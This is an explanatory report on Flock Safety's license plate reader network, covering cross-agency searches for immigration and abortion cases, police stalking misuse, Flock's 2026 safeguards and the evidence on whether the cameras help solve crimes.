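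Separately, anyone on the internet could watch live feeds from some of Flock's video cameras (not its plate readers) without physical access to the devices. Benn Jordan, a YouTuber and technologist, discovered the exposure, and reporters at 404 Media confirmed it by watching the feeds. In one feed, a camera in Brookhaven, Georgia, zoomed in on a man rollerblading along a path and followed him.

In 2026 Flock Safety said that online claims it had been hacked were false or misleading, and that it had hired the security firm Bishop Fox for its annual penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. The company may be right that nobody hacked it, since people don't have to hack a feed to view it if it has no password. The white paper covered devices and apps, so its findings are weak evidence about the security of the cloud database where Flock keeps the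 plate reads.

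## How police agencies search one another's cameras

A police officer can trace a car across state lines from a desk if the officer's department has joined National Lookup, Flock's search tool covering the cameras of every agency that shares its license plate reads nationwide. About 75% of Flock's police customers had joined, the company told Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, according to the ACLU. Many of the complaints that cities later gave as reasons for leaving Flock stemmed from this feature.

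### What a department can share

Each customer's cameras form a network, and an administrator at the police department decides who else can search it. Langley described the options in Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025). A department can let only its own officers see its plate reads. It can also share them with agencies it picks one by one, all agencies within a certain distance (such as 10 miles), agencies across its state, or every agency in the country that has joined the national search.

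Police agencies that join Flock's national search can search other agencies' cameras but must share their own data in return. Capitola, a small California city with 10 cameras, opted in to a tool that let its police search nationwide and let out-of-state police search its license plate data, a Flock spokesperson told Santa Cruz Local (2025). An agency joins by checking a single box, according to Flock documentation cited in the University of Washington Center for Human Rights' *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025).

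Private customers that share their cameras with police cannot search police cameras in return. The police in Yakima, Washington, had access to cameras at 92 Lowe's hardware stores, some in other states.

Flock has narrowed these options since August 2025, when it removed federal agencies from the statewide and national searches. A federal agency now has to ask each department for access separately. A year later, Flock announced a filter by type of offense. Langley (2026) wrote in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* that a city could use it to let a neighboring city search its cameras for stolen cars and missing people but block searches related to immigration.

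### A national search, step by step

The national search accepts only complete plate numbers, not partial plates or descriptions. An officer who has only a name must find the plate elsewhere. In the Texas case described below, a sergeant looked up a woman's address in a commercial database, identified her vehicle and ran its plate through Flock.

The officer then chooses how far back to look and enters a reason. Flock has long required a reason, but officers could type almost anything, including "investigation." Since July 2025, departments have also been able to require a case number, and Flock's new rule makes one mandatory by the end of 2026, except in emergencies. Officers generally run these searches without a warrant, which several lawsuits challenge.

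The search returns matching plate reads from every participating network. If a car has never left Georgia, any results will come from Georgia, even though the search covered cameras across the country.

Finally, the system adds an audit log entry for the searching agency and for every agency whose cameras the search covered. According to the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, an entry included the officer, the agency, the plate, the time, the stated reason and the number of networks and cameras searched, but not the results. Flock says it keeps these entries permanently.

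A single national search leaves an entry in thousands of logs, so the totals for one town can mislead. Outside agencies searched Capitola's plate reads more than three million times in 2024 and early 2025, or over 7,000 times a day, though the town had only 10 cameras. Very few of those searches can have been aimed at Capitola in particular. The total includes every search that could have found a car there, and the log does not show how many did.

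In January 2026 Flock told customers in an email that their logs of searches by outside agencies would no longer include the officer's name, the plate or the typed reason. *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup After Public Records Expose Search* (2026), a post on Have I Been Flocked, a site critical of the company, quotes the email. Flock said the change would protect officers and active investigations. The concern is reasonable, since residents had been obtaining the logs through public records requests and publishing them. But reporters and researchers used the typed reasons to find most of the searches described in this section.

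### Why each new agency matters

On March 6, 2025, Dallas police ran a series of searches that each covered 77,771 cameras in 6,674 networks. A Texas search two months later covered 83,345 cameras. Other customers had added the extra cameras, so Dallas police gained them without taking any action.

Police value the ability to search other agencies' cameras most, because criminals cross city and state lines and a detective rarely knows in advance which town's camera will have photographed a car. Flock says it built the national search to help solve crimes such as human trafficking and find missing people. Langley also cites cases in which local police used the cameras alongside federal agents, including a child sex trafficking investigation in Taylor, Michigan, that led to seven arrests.

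The same growth worries opponents. Suppose 5,000 agencies share their cameras nationwide and one more town joins. Its police can then search the cameras of all 5,000, and officers at those agencies can search the town's. If one in a hundred of those agencies ignored the town's rules, that would be 50 agencies. The town council has no authority over the other agencies, and some are in states whose laws on immigration or abortion are the opposite of those in the town's state.

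Edwin Yohnka of the ACLU of Illinois said Flock had marketed itself to towns in his state as a solution to local crime. "But this is really a national system of data," he told 404 Media.

### Searches for immigration agents

Yohnka was responding to the story that first made the national search controversial. In May 2025, *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* (Koebler, 2025) reported that local police were searching Flock's cameras on behalf of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which had no contract with the company.

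Researchers who wanted to remain anonymous used a public records request to obtain Danville, Illinois's log of outside searches from June 1, 2024, to May 5, 2025. The log held millions of entries from police departments around the country. The researchers found immigration-related words in the reason field of more than 4,000 searches, including "immigration," "ICE WARRANT" and "ICE+ERO." ERO is Enforcement and Removal Operations, the part of ICE that handles deportations.

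Searches that mention ICE appear in the log under both Biden and Trump, but every search with "immigration" as its stated reason came after President Trump's inauguration. Some later accounts, including BGR's, incorrectly date all of these searches to after the inauguration.

The figure of 4,000 could be too high or too low. Many entries listed HSI, or Homeland Security Investigations, a division of ICE that also investigates drug smuggling and other crimes. Police in Evanston, Illinois, said they had helped HSI find a member of a retail theft ring. The Missouri State Highway Patrol said that a search it had labeled "immigration" came from a traffic stop with signs of human trafficking. But the count also leaves out searches that officers ran to help ICE if they entered a vaguer reason.

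Flock replied that its customers own and control all of their data and choose whom to share it with. It also pointed to the log as proof that its system is open to inspection. That is partly true, since without the log nobody outside the police would have known about the outside searches. But Danville's police chief and mayor denied that anything improper was happening, and the chief did not answer follow-up questions about the outside searches in his department's log.

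In August 2025 it emerged that Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which includes the Border Patrol, had been searching more than 80,000 Flock cameras itself, without needing to ask local police, according to 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide*. Flock had earlier made the arrangement sound like a small pilot program in which individual departments agreed to share. One department told reporters it had not known it was sharing with CBP. Flock paused all its federal pilots, and Langley admitted the company had "inadvertently provided inaccurate information."

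Removing federal users did not stop local officers from searching on their behalf. 404 Media found that state wildlife officers in Florida were still running searches for ICE in January 2026, and that each search covered more than 5,000 networks.

### The Texas abortion search

On May 9, 2025, a sergeant in the sheriff's office of Johnson County, Texas, searched for a woman's car and gave the reason "had an abortion, search for female." The search covered a month of plate reads from 83,345 cameras, including some in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal. Cox and Koebler reported the search later that month in *A Texas Cop Searched License Plate Cameras Nationwide*, after it appeared in the logs of police departments in those two states.

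Sheriff Adam King said the woman had given herself an abortion and that her family feared she would bleed to death. He said deputies wanted to get her to a hospital and that his office had searched nationwide to cover "every possibility." Flock's cameras had photographed her car in Dallas, but he said deputies did not find her through them. Langley called the coverage misleading and wrote that the woman had been a missing person and was never under criminal investigation.

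Records EFF later obtained contradict much of this. The incident report and a sworn affidavit by the lead detective both describe a "death investigation" of a "non-viable fetus." The woman's partner called the sheriff's office more than two weeks after the abortion. Deputies collected his photographs and the medication's packaging. They also asked the district attorney's office whether they could charge the woman, and prosecutors said state law did not allow it.

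EFF's records also show an earlier search with the same stated reason, covering one week of license plate reads from 17,684 cameras. Both searches listed the case number of the death investigation.

The best support for the sheriff is a report by the sergeant who ran the searches. He wrote that deputies at the house had told him about a large amount of blood, and that he was worried the partner had hurt the woman and her children. But he wrote this on June 5, after the story had become a national controversy, and the detective's affidavit does not mention blood. The sergeant may have been sincerely worried about her while his colleagues were investigating her, but the claim that she was never under investigation is much harder to defend.

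No one charged the woman. About a week after the search, she went to the sheriff's office to report that her partner had choked her and held a gun to her head. During that visit, deputies questioned her about the abortion and looked through her text messages. Her partner now faces charges over the assault.

### What officials and researchers found in two states

The Texas and immigration searches prompted closer checks in Illinois, which since 2024 has barred police from sharing plate data for investigations of immigration status or out-of-state abortions. Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias audited a sample of 12 police agencies and announced in August 2025 that Flock had violated state law by giving CBP access to Illinois cameras. His office said Flock lacked proper safeguards and its leaders had been unaware of the CBP pilot, according to Wednesday Journal (2025). Giannoulias did not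 say CBP had been looking for immigration-related information, according to an Associated Press report carried by Capitol Fax (2025).

For the University of Washington study, researchers requested search logs and sharing settings from 48 police agencies in Washington state, which restricts how local police can help with immigration enforcement. Of the 22 agencies whose logs they list, 17 had at least one search by the Border Patrol in 2025.

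At least eight agencies in the study had agreed to share with the Border Patrol, naming it as a partner in their settings. At least 10 others had not, but the Border Patrol's searches still appeared in their logs. The researchers could not tell whether Flock had given the Border Patrol special access or those departments had checked the box for the national search without realizing what it included.

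The settings page may not have helped them find out. In Renton, a Seattle suburb, it listed 91 organizations whose cameras the police could search, while the log showed Renton officers searching up to 6,511 networks. The national search probably accounts for the gap, but an administrator who read only the list would have greatly underestimated the system's size.

Only Olympia, Mount Vernon and the Kittitas County sheriff had logs with no sign of searches by or for immigration agents. The researchers attribute this to the three agencies sharing only within Washington. That fits Olympia and Mount Vernon, but the study's table shows Kittitas County sharing with organizations outside the state, and the sheriff's log covers a single month.

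### Santa Cruz

California has stricter rules than either state. A state law, SB 34, bars police from sharing plate data with any out-of-state or federal agency for any purpose. The city of Santa Cruz unknowingly broke that rule for months.

A retired network security analyst who lives in the county found the problem in neighboring Capitola. In October 2025 he obtained the city's log of outside searches, which omitted the officers' reasons. Other departments had released logs of the same national searches that included the reasons, so he matched the entries by time to fill them in. A reporter at Santa Cruz Local repeated the analysis and found that out-of-state agencies had made more than 200 immigration-related searches of Capitola's license plate records.

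On November 18 the Santa Cruz police chief, Bernie Escalante, told the city council that his department had also unintentionally shared license plate reads out of state until Flock shut off the access on February 11, 2025. Lookout Santa Cruz reported that he blamed Flock and said there was no evidence that out-of-state agencies had accessed the city's data. But if the city's cameras were part of the national search, every national search in that period would have covered them, as happened in Capitola.

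Escalante also took Santa Cruz out of the statewide search and said the department would consider requests from other California agencies case by case. Three weeks earlier he had called case-by-case review too burdensome, because other agencies searched the city's license plate records hundreds or thousands of times a day.

In December, Santa Cruz Local (2025) reported that 32 California agencies had used the statewide search to check the city's plate reads nearly 4,000 times between June 2024 and October 2025, giving reasons that included immigration-related terms. Many of the searches seemed to be on behalf of a particular federal agent. Escalante replied that some could be legal, since HSI also investigates ordinary crimes.

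Flock had meanwhile changed its system for California. Flock Safety (2026) listed the steps in a letter to police departments there:

- It turned off the national search for all California agencies. The letter dates this to March 2025, a month later than Escalante did.
- In June 2025 it blocked out-of-state agencies from setting up sharing with California agencies, and ended the arrangements that remained.
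- In July 2025 it began blocking searches whose stated reason contained words related to immigration or reproductive health care.
- In December 2025 it began requiring officers to choose a type of offense from a list.

Few searches of Santa Cruz's license plate reads mentioned immigration after July 2025, but many of the same agencies later ran hundreds of searches with no case number and no reason beyond "investigation." The log doesn't show whether officers stopped helping immigration agents or just stopped recording it. A filter that blocks certain words also gives officers a reason to avoid them.

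The council voted 6–1 on January 13, 2026, to end the contract. City staff had been negotiating stronger terms with Flock, but three councilmembers cut that work short. One of them, Susie O'Hara, said the city could not guarantee that others would use its data in keeping with its values, and that Flock's leaders had too often dismissed valid concerns, Lookout Santa Cruz and Santa Cruz Local (2026) reported. Another, Shebreh Kalantari-Johnson, had voted for the original contract but said the political climate and new information about the company had changed her mind.

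The police wanted to keep the cameras. Escalante said they had helped his officers make 26 arrests between June 2024 and September 2025. Sonja Brunner, who cast the only vote against ending the contract, proposed sharing license plate reads only with local agencies and with neighboring counties that promised not to search on behalf of federal agencies. Her motion, which also called for independent audits to check compliance, was not seconded.

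By then Flock had blocked out-of-state searches for almost a year, so the council was mostly voting on whether it trusted Flock and other California police. The contract ended only about six weeks early, around February 12 instead of March 27. The council left open the option of using another company's plate readers, which disappointed most of the residents who spoke. Santa Cruz was the first of several California cities to reconsider Flock, according to LAist.

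### Whether customers control their data

Throughout these disputes, Flock has said that its customers own their data and decide who can see it. "It is a local decision," Langley wrote in June 2025. The company also denies compiling the reads into a national database. Each customer's reads may well be legally separate, but that makes little difference to an officer who can search thousands of networks with one query.

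The facts in Capitola are fairly favorable to Flock, because the city's police opted in to the national search and their log recorded every outside search. The police did not realize what they had agreed to until the analyst told them, eight months after Flock had turned the feature off. Police elsewhere also seem to have rarely checked their logs. Sedro-Woolley, Washington, told the university researchers that it had no logs to release because it had never run the reports.

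The case of Mountain View, California, where the police chief shut down all the cameras in February 2026, is harder to reconcile with Flock's position. City policy required the police to approve each outside agency individually, but the statewide search was on for 29 of the city's 30 cameras from the time they were installed, without the police knowing, according to the City of Berkeley. San José Spotlight reported that more than 250 agencies the city had never approved ran about 600,000 searches over a year.

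Flock notified police agencies that a system issue had switched on nationwide sharing for some of them without their knowledge, according to the Santa Barbara County Sheriff's Office. The sheriff's office had turned the feature off when it installed its cameras, and found it still off when it checked its settings and logs.

Flock's own decisions have also protected data more effectively than local ones. A civil grand jury in San Mateo County, which has more than 500 plate readers, found that police there had become notably better at keeping data within California, and it attributed most of the improvement to stricter default settings from Flock. Before that, departments had not complied with a law that took effect in 2016, even though they owned the data.

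Even correct settings cannot control how an approved partner uses its access. *San Francisco Police Cuts Off Proxied License Plate Queries* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in May 2026 San Francisco police found 299 searches that a regional intelligence center had run for federal or out-of-state agencies over about a year. The police had given the center, a California agency, permission to search their license plate reads, and they cut off its access after finding the searches.

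## Police misuse and Flock's safeguards

Sharing settings control which agencies can search a town's cameras, but an officer with a valid login can still run a search for personal reasons, such as to find an ex-girlfriend's car. On August 4, 2026, the Washington Post published a count of officers accused of this kind of misuse, and nine days later Flock announced changes to its product.

### How an officer can track someone

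Police leaders decide which employees get a login. An employee with a login needs only a plate number to track a car, and anyone who has dated or lived with the driver can easily get that number. One search shows where the car has been, and repeating it keeps the record up to date. Adding the plate to a hot list is even easier, because the officer then gets an alert each time a camera reads the plate.

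Michael Steffman, the police chief of Braselton, looked up the license plates of his ex-girlfriend, Marci Bakely, and her teenage daughter about 600 times, many of them between midnight and 4 a.m. Bakely, who lives 15 miles away in Jefferson, Georgia, could not work out how he always knew where she was. She asked mechanics three times to check her car for a tracker, according to the Post's investigation, which also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026).

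Steffman eventually told Bakely that he had used Flock, but claimed he had done so only once. She learned that this was false from Have I Been Flocked, the site that publishes police search logs. A judge refused her a restraining order for lack of evidence. State agents arrested Steffman in November 2025 on charges that included stalking, and he died before trial.

Flock required officers to give a reason for each search, but nothing checked whether the reason was true. An officer in Waukesha, Wisconsin, ran nearly 400 searches with a single period as the reason, and the department retrained him after the Wisconsin Examiner asked about it. The Examiner also cited an audit of 11.4 million searches nationwide, in which 22,743, or about 1 in 500, had only dots as the reason.

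Vague search reasons that sound legitimate are a bigger problem. Prosecutors charged a Milwaukee officer who allegedly used 179 searches to track two people, including a romantic partner. He had entered "investigation," the most common reason that Wisconsin police gave in the first half of 2025, according to the Wisconsin Examiner. A supervisor reading the log could not have distinguished his searches from a colleague's legitimate ones. In Joplin, Missouri, a local activist group found that 85% of searches had a one-word reason and less than 3% were linked to a criminal case.

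### The known cases

The Post found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing plate readers. Flock's system was involved in 46 of the cases and competitors' products in the rest. That is probably why an Associated Press story by Rankin and Lauer (2026), *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*, gives the Post's count as nearly 50.

In 26 of the 50 cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officer had spied on a wife, a girlfriend, an ex, an ex's new partner or a woman he wanted to meet. In other cases they did not say whom the officer was watching, so the true number may be higher.

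Local news outlets had already covered many of the cases, and the Institute for Justice had compiled some of them. The Post reviewed thousands of pages of court documents and internal police reports and interviewed seven alleged victims. Its list includes convictions and accusations that no court has tested.

By August 13, the Post had confirmed more than a dozen further cases, according to its follow-up story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026). Ingraham's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) reports that the Institute for Justice's database contains more than 100 incidents, but that these include wrongful stops. The two totals are therefore not comparable.

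Three cases from the summer and fall of 2026 show how much "misuse" can vary:

- **Savannah, Georgia.** The police department fired six employees, four of them officers, in the week of Flock's announcement. It accused them of searching for friends and family and of letting an officer from another agency use the city's cameras. Authorities later arrested three former officers and a former civilian employee, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *4 former Savannah police employees arrested for misusing Flock cameras* (2026).
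- **Reynoldsburg, Ohio.** Two officers resigned during an investigation in this suburb of Columbus. One had used the cameras more than 40 times to track down a former domestic partner, Axios reported.
- **University of Georgia.** A civilian IT employee of the campus police ran 85 unauthorized searches. He was looking for a car that had hit his wife's, in 19 searches, and for a red pickup truck that he linked to a theft at a business where he was a customer, in the other 66, according to WSB-TV's *UGA PD employee misused Flock safety searches 85 times* (2026).

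The university first described its case in much milder terms. Its September statement, UGA Today's *UGA Police Department disciplines IT employee for unauthorized Flock use* (2026), said the employee had accessed the system "twice," apparently counting the two incidents rather than the searches. The university found nothing criminal, but it suspended him without pay for 20 business days and demoted him.

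The number of searches is a poor guide to how serious a case is. The Georgia employee ran about twice as many searches as the Reynoldsburg officer, but he was looking into crimes that victims had reported, while the officer was looking for a former partner.

### What an audit can and cannot prove

In Hall County, northeast of Atlanta, the sheriff's office reviewed 758 Flock searches and flagged 85 of them, or 11%, as anomalous or suspicious. (The University of Georgia case also involved 85 searches, by coincidence.) Investigators later linked some of the 85 to legitimate work, including homicide and stolen vehicle cases, ABC News reported. So fewer than 85 searches were improper, but the exact number is not public.

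The 11% also covers only the 758 searches reviewed, not all Hall County searches. Sheriff Gerald Couch said in WSB-TV's *Deputy suspected of misusing Flock resigns, 7th departure from same sheriff’s office* that the review was based on an audit from Flock, which had reported "irregularities" to his office. If Flock's software picked out those searches because they looked odd, the suspicious share of all searches would probably be much lower.

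The audit found misuse. Seven employees resigned or lost their jobs, and Couch referred all seven cases for possible charges. One deputy had searched for various plates while off duty. An investigator can establish this kind of misuse by comparing the log with the work schedule.

An audit is less useful when an officer runs a search for someone else. Another Hall County deputy ran 10 unauthorized searches at the request of a co-worker who had no access, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Hall County Flock audit exposes more unauthorized searches*. The log would have contained only the deputy's name, so investigators would have had to question people to learn about the co-worker. An audit also cannot show what an officer did with a result after the search.

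A clean audit has similar limits. Police in McDonough, Georgia, reviewed 32 flagged searches and judged all of them legitimate, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *No misuse of Flock cameras in McDonough, audit reveals*. The department may well be right, but it did not explain why the searches had been flagged, and nobody outside it seems to have checked its conclusion.

Audits also miss cases. Police in Athens-Clarke County, Georgia, fired a criminal intelligence analyst supervisor who had allegedly searched for his ex-wife's car many times in 2025. The department began investigating only after she complained, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Athens-Clarke County police fire employee over alleged Flock camera misuse*.

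### Why nobody knows the rate of misuse

Flock told the Post that officers who misuse its system are a small share of its 140,000 active users. David Ulevitch, a partner at Flock investor Andreessen Horowitz, called the number of cases "infinitesimally small." The 46 cases amount to about one per 3,000 users.

That figure includes only the people who got caught. The ACLU pointed out that Flock's audits could be catching 95% of violators or 5%. With 46 known cases, the total would be about 48 violators (1 in 2,900 users) at a 95% detection rate, or 920 (about 1 in 150) at 5%.

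The number of known cases also depends on how hard each state looks. The Georgia council that certifies police officers had 38 open cases of alleged Flock misuse in September 2026, not far below the Post's count for the whole country a month earlier. It seems more likely that Georgia's agencies had checked their logs than that its officers are worse than others. Even Georgia's figure is incomplete, because police agencies there do not have to report minor discipline to the council.

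An Idaho sheriff searched for his wife's car several times a day but faced no charges. The state's attorney general said that misusing a plate reader was not itself a crime in Idaho, and that he could not prove any other offense beyond a reasonable doubt.

### The shorter retention period

On August 13, Flock announced that it was cutting the default retention period from 30 days to seven. If every customer used the default, the amount of stored data would fall by more than three-quarters. At 20 billion reads a month, the system would hold about 4.7 billion reads at any time instead of about 20 billion.

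The actual reduction will be much smaller at first, because the new default applies only to new police customers. Existing customers keep their current retention periods unless they change them, Langley wrote. If customers that account for a quarter of all reads switched to seven days and the others stayed at 30, Flock would still hold about 16 billion reads. Hall County has cut its retention period to seven days, and neighboring Gwinnett County chose 15, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Agencies can keep reads for up to a year if an elected official or governing body approves.

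A shorter retention period limits how far back an officer can look. An officer searching for his ex-wife's car for the first time would see where she went last week, but not last month. A shorter period does much less to protect people from persistent stalkers. Steffman searched for Bakely's car over about 13 months, often many times a week. With seven-day retention, one search a week would still have given him a continuous record. Hot-list alerts also work the same no matter how long the system keeps its reads.

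The change includes an exception, Evidence Mode, which lets police keep reads for longer when an investigation needs them. The ACLU said the shorter period might be "a step in the right direction," but it recommends 48 hours. It also quoted a Flock statement that data is preserved when a search is "tied to a case number." Flock will soon require a case number for every search, so the results of every search could be saved indefinitely.

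Langley's own post describes Evidence Mode more narrowly, saying that detectives choose specific reads to preserve for an active investigation. If that is right, most reads will still be deleted on schedule. The ACLU's remaining objection is that a single search can return many cars whose drivers nobody suspects of anything.

In *Too Little, Too Late* (2026), EFF called the new default the most consequential reform but objected to letting a company decide how much privacy people get.

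### Mandatory case numbers

Before each search, officers will have to enter a code from their department's records system that ties the search to a case. Previously, each department decided whether to require this. If officers skip the code in an emergency, the system will flag the search for review.

The rule should stop many searches out of curiosity, and it prevents officers from entering only a period as the reason for a search. It will not stop an officer from copying the number of an unrelated case, and Langley's post does not mention any check that the plate belongs to the case. Flock seems to expect some cheating, because, according to Kantra (2026), its audit tool looks for officers who search for the same plate under several case numbers.

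The ACLU said officers had easily got around Flock's earlier attempts to control the reasons they gave for searches, including by typing "hehehe." It said a later drop-down menu of offense types merely gave them a list of acceptable answers, and asked why an ineffective optional measure would work better if it were mandatory.

This seems too harsh, because a supervisor can use a case number to pull the file and check whether the car is in it. Jay Stanley, one of the ACLU's own policy analysts, had told the Post days earlier that every search should require a case number because it would "make lying harder" and detection easier. But he added that this would help only in a department "well-managed enough to care."

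Some departments have added safeguards beyond Flock's. The University of Georgia police now require a sergeant or higher-ranking officer to approve every search, and Gwinnett County has supervisors review the justifications for searches. Hall County cut the number of people with access from 124 to 24. Requiring approval in advance is slower, but it gives a second person the chance to stop an improper search.

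### Automated audits and lockouts

Flock will also require police customers to use Audit Assistance, the tool it launched in April. The software looks for unusual activity, such as repeated searches for one plate or bursts of searches in the middle of the night, and alerts an administrator. About a quarter of agencies had turned it on when the Post published its investigation, and more than a third had by August 13. Flock also promised a feature that would lock users out after abnormal activity until an administrator reviews it.

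This change is the best suited of them all to catching someone like Steffman, because software can easily detect hundreds of searches for one woman's car. Savannah's police said they learned of the misuse there through Flock's audit function, and the sheriff of Bibb County, Georgia, credited the tool with uncovering three former deputies accused of tracking people they knew. A single search to find out where someone was last night would be much harder to detect.

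The software compares searches with an agency's normal use, so some misuse could look normal in a department where it is common. A former officer fired by the Niceville, Florida, department over 192 improper searches said "pretty much everybody" there misused the system. His chief said an audit had found only one person out of compliance.

Someone also has to act on the alerts. In some towns the Flock administrator is the police chief, and some of the officers in the Post's cases were chiefs. In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an internal affairs detective who had been investigating a colleague's misuse of Flock and had allegedly misused it himself. The Institute for Justice (2026) said its lawsuit against Norfolk had shown that reviews fail when the people assigned to them are understaffed. Langley told the Post he hoped mayors and city managers would push for regular audits or outside supervision.

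The ACLU's main objection is that nobody independent has tested the tool. Flock points to the arrests that followed its alerts. Langley told the Post that "Flock actually found cops that abused their power" and that he wants "to find all of them." The arrests show that the tool catches some people, but it would take an independent test to show how many it misses. Flock will not disclose what triggers an alert, because that would help officers avoid detection. This is a good reason not to publish the criteria, but Flock could show them to an evaluator in confidence.

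Couch, the Hall County sheriff, blamed both his profession and the company. He said Flock had failed "from the beginning" by not giving agencies audit tools. A Flock spokesperson replied that detailed audit logs had existed since "Day 1." Both are right. The logs existed, but for most of Flock's history departments had to read through them on their own to find misuse, and many evidently did not.

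Outsiders now have a harder time reviewing search logs. Bakely discovered the extent of the searches because published logs included plate numbers. Flock has removed plate numbers from its logs of searches by outside agencies, so a woman whose ex works for another town's police can no longer find her plate in her own town's log. His department should still have a record of any search.

### The contract and the January 1 deadline

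In the announcement, Langley promised a plain-English, section-by-section explanation of the existing contract, but no new terms of use. Some of the contract's wording had confused people about who owns the data. The explanation may help a city council understand what it is signing, but it would not stop misuse. Flock's contracts already limited police to "bona fide investigations," and the officers in the Post's cases allegedly searched for private reasons anyway.

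Police customers have until January 1, 2027, to adopt the case numbers and the audit tool. Most departments had left these safeguards off while they were optional. Langley said he had hoped local lawmakers would require them, but "they haven't." The mandate is a change of position for Langley, who told Forbes in 2025 that it was not Flock's job "to police the police." Max Isaacs of the Policing Project at New York University's law school welcomed the case number rule but said the system should have worked that way from the start.

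The deadline does not cover everyone who uses the cameras. Businesses and homeowners' associations have them too, but Flock Safety lists the mandatory case codes and audits as changes for law enforcement customers. A homeowners' association board member who wants to know when a neighbor comes home is therefore unlikely to face either check. In August, Flock made multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, mandatory for all users. This makes a stolen password less useful but does not stop people from misusing their own accounts.

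Flock's critics and Langley agree that company rules are not enough. Isaacs said the law should require safeguards like case numbers. Langley told CNN (2026) that he would like states to require audits and impose harsher penalties. Thirteen states already require police to audit their use of plate readers, according to the Policing Project. The larger disagreement is about warrants. The Institute for Justice called Flock's changes "window dressing" because police would still decide whom to search for, and it wants judges to make that decision. Flock says it cannot require a warrant, and its defenders argue that waiting for one could delay police when someone is in danger.

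### The product promised in December

When Flock announced its layoffs on December 2, it also promised a new product to protect its plate readers from misuse. ABC News reported that the company expected to introduce it within weeks but did not say how it would work. Primack described it as the first such product in a larger effort, to which Flock planned to add resources even as it cut staff.

The product would be most useful if it addressed what the August changes missed. For example, it could check whether a plate appears in the case an officer cites, or alert someone outside the department about a police chief's searches.

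## Evidence on whether the cameras help solve crimes

Supporters say Flock's cameras help police solve particular cases, raise the share of crimes solved, and reduce crime. There is good evidence that the cameras help in particular cases and some evidence that they reduce car theft. The evidence that they raise the share of crimes solved is much weaker.

Investigation records can show what a camera contributed to a case, but usually not whether police would have solved it anyway. To learn whether cameras raise the clearance rate, the share of reported crimes that police solve, researchers have to compare departments that have cameras with similar departments that don't. To learn whether cameras affect crime rates, they have to make the same comparison and also account for everything else that pushes crime up or down.

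### Cases the cameras helped solve

Police searching for the Brown University gunman used Flock's cameras to find a plate number from a description of a gray Nissan. The description came from a homeless man who slept in the building's basement and had posted on Reddit, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Several Central Texas cities no longer have license plate readers*. With the plate number, police found the suspect's real name on the car's rental agreement, CBS News reported. Investigators also tracked the car to Brookline, Massachusetts, where they believe he killed an MIT professor, and to a storage unit in New Hampshire, where they found him dead.

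A Providence official called a picture of the plate from the day before the shooting "instrumental," according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Data privacy concerns spark debate on the future of Flock cameras* (2026). That seems right, but the cameras didn't help until the witness came forward, because nobody had a reason to look for the car before then. Without the cameras, police could have searched video and rental records for a gray Nissan with Florida plates, which might have worked, though probably more slowly.

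In San Francisco, Flock's cameras alerted police to a suspect's car, and a police drone then filmed a burglary in progress and followed the car. Officers arrested three people and returned the stolen property, according to the City of San Francisco's *San Francisco police using new technology*.

Police also used Flock to track and arrest a former North Carolina officer who, authorities say, had threatened a mass shooting at a Louisiana festival, according to MPR News' *Amid public backlash, surveillance tech company Flock announces platform changes*. Preventing a shooting would be better than solving one, but nobody can know whether he would have carried out the threat.

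The San Diego Police Department said plate readers helped in a third of the city's 35 homicides in 2024, and that four of those cases would have gone unsolved without them. Most departments have not made this kind of estimate. If the estimate is right, the readers raised the city's homicide clearance rate by about 11 percentage points. It is the department's own judgment, but detectives are fairly well placed to know when a plate was their only lead.

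### Hits, arrests and solved cases in Austin

Many departments publish figures on how much they use the cameras rather than how many crimes the cameras help solve. Austin's city auditor reviewed the first nine months of the city's pilot, from March to December 2024. The table uses the audit results reported in Austin Monitor's *Audit flags oversight gaps in APD license plate reader pilot* (2025).

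| Stage | Number | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | About 75 million | |
| Hot-list matches | About 13,000 | 1 in 5,800 |
| Arrests | 165 | 1 in 79 |
| Prosecutions | About 134 | 4 in 5 |

Some matches are false alerts. Police can't act on others because no officer is nearby, and a single wanted car can produce a match at every camera it passes.

Arrest counts also don't measure how many cases were solved. The Austin Chronicle (2025) reported that an assistant police chief told the council most of the Austin arrests were for stolen vehicle offenses or outstanding warrants. People arrested on warrants had already been identified, so those arrests may not solve any new crime, but arresting one car thief can clear several thefts.

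Austin Police Chief Lisa Davis credited the city's license plate reader system with 176 stolen vehicle recoveries and called it an "effective investigative tool," according to Community Impact's *Austin police license plate readers get temporary extension ahead of audit* (2025). These results are not Flock's alone, because the city added more than 200 vehicle-mounted Axon cameras to its 40 fixed Flock cameras in September 2024, according to the City of Austin. The city has since taken its Flock cameras down.

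### Whether police solve more crimes

In early 2024 Flock claimed that its technology was "instrumental in solving 10 percent of reported crime in the U.S." The claim came from a study that combined a spring 2023 survey of Flock's police customers with FBI data, according to Flock Safety's *How Many Crimes Do Automated License Plate Readers (ALPRs) Solve, Anyway?* Two Flock employees wrote the study after consulting two academics, according to IPVM's *Flock exploiting the use of academics in study, reports 404 Media*.

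One of those academics, Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, later said he "would have done things much differently." He told 404 Media, for its article *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*, that police departments' records were "too varied and incomplete" for meaningful statistical analysis.

The study also found that one additional camera per officer was associated with a 9.1% higher clearance rate. Atlanta, which has about 1,800 officers, would need about 1,800 more cameras to add one per officer. The result is only a correlation, and departments that can afford many cameras may solve more crimes for other reasons.

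In May 2026, Flock Safety published a new estimate in *How Effective Is Flock?*, saying its products had assisted in 20% of the cases its police customers solved in 2025. Nearly 700 agencies answered the survey, but the 20% is based on 307 agencies' own estimates of their share. Flock gave more weight to departments with more crime.

The survey had no comparison group, and police may count a case as assisted by Flock even if they would have solved it without the cameras. Departments that like Flock were also probably more likely to reply. The company checked that respondents resembled its other customers in population size, but that doesn't rule out this bias.

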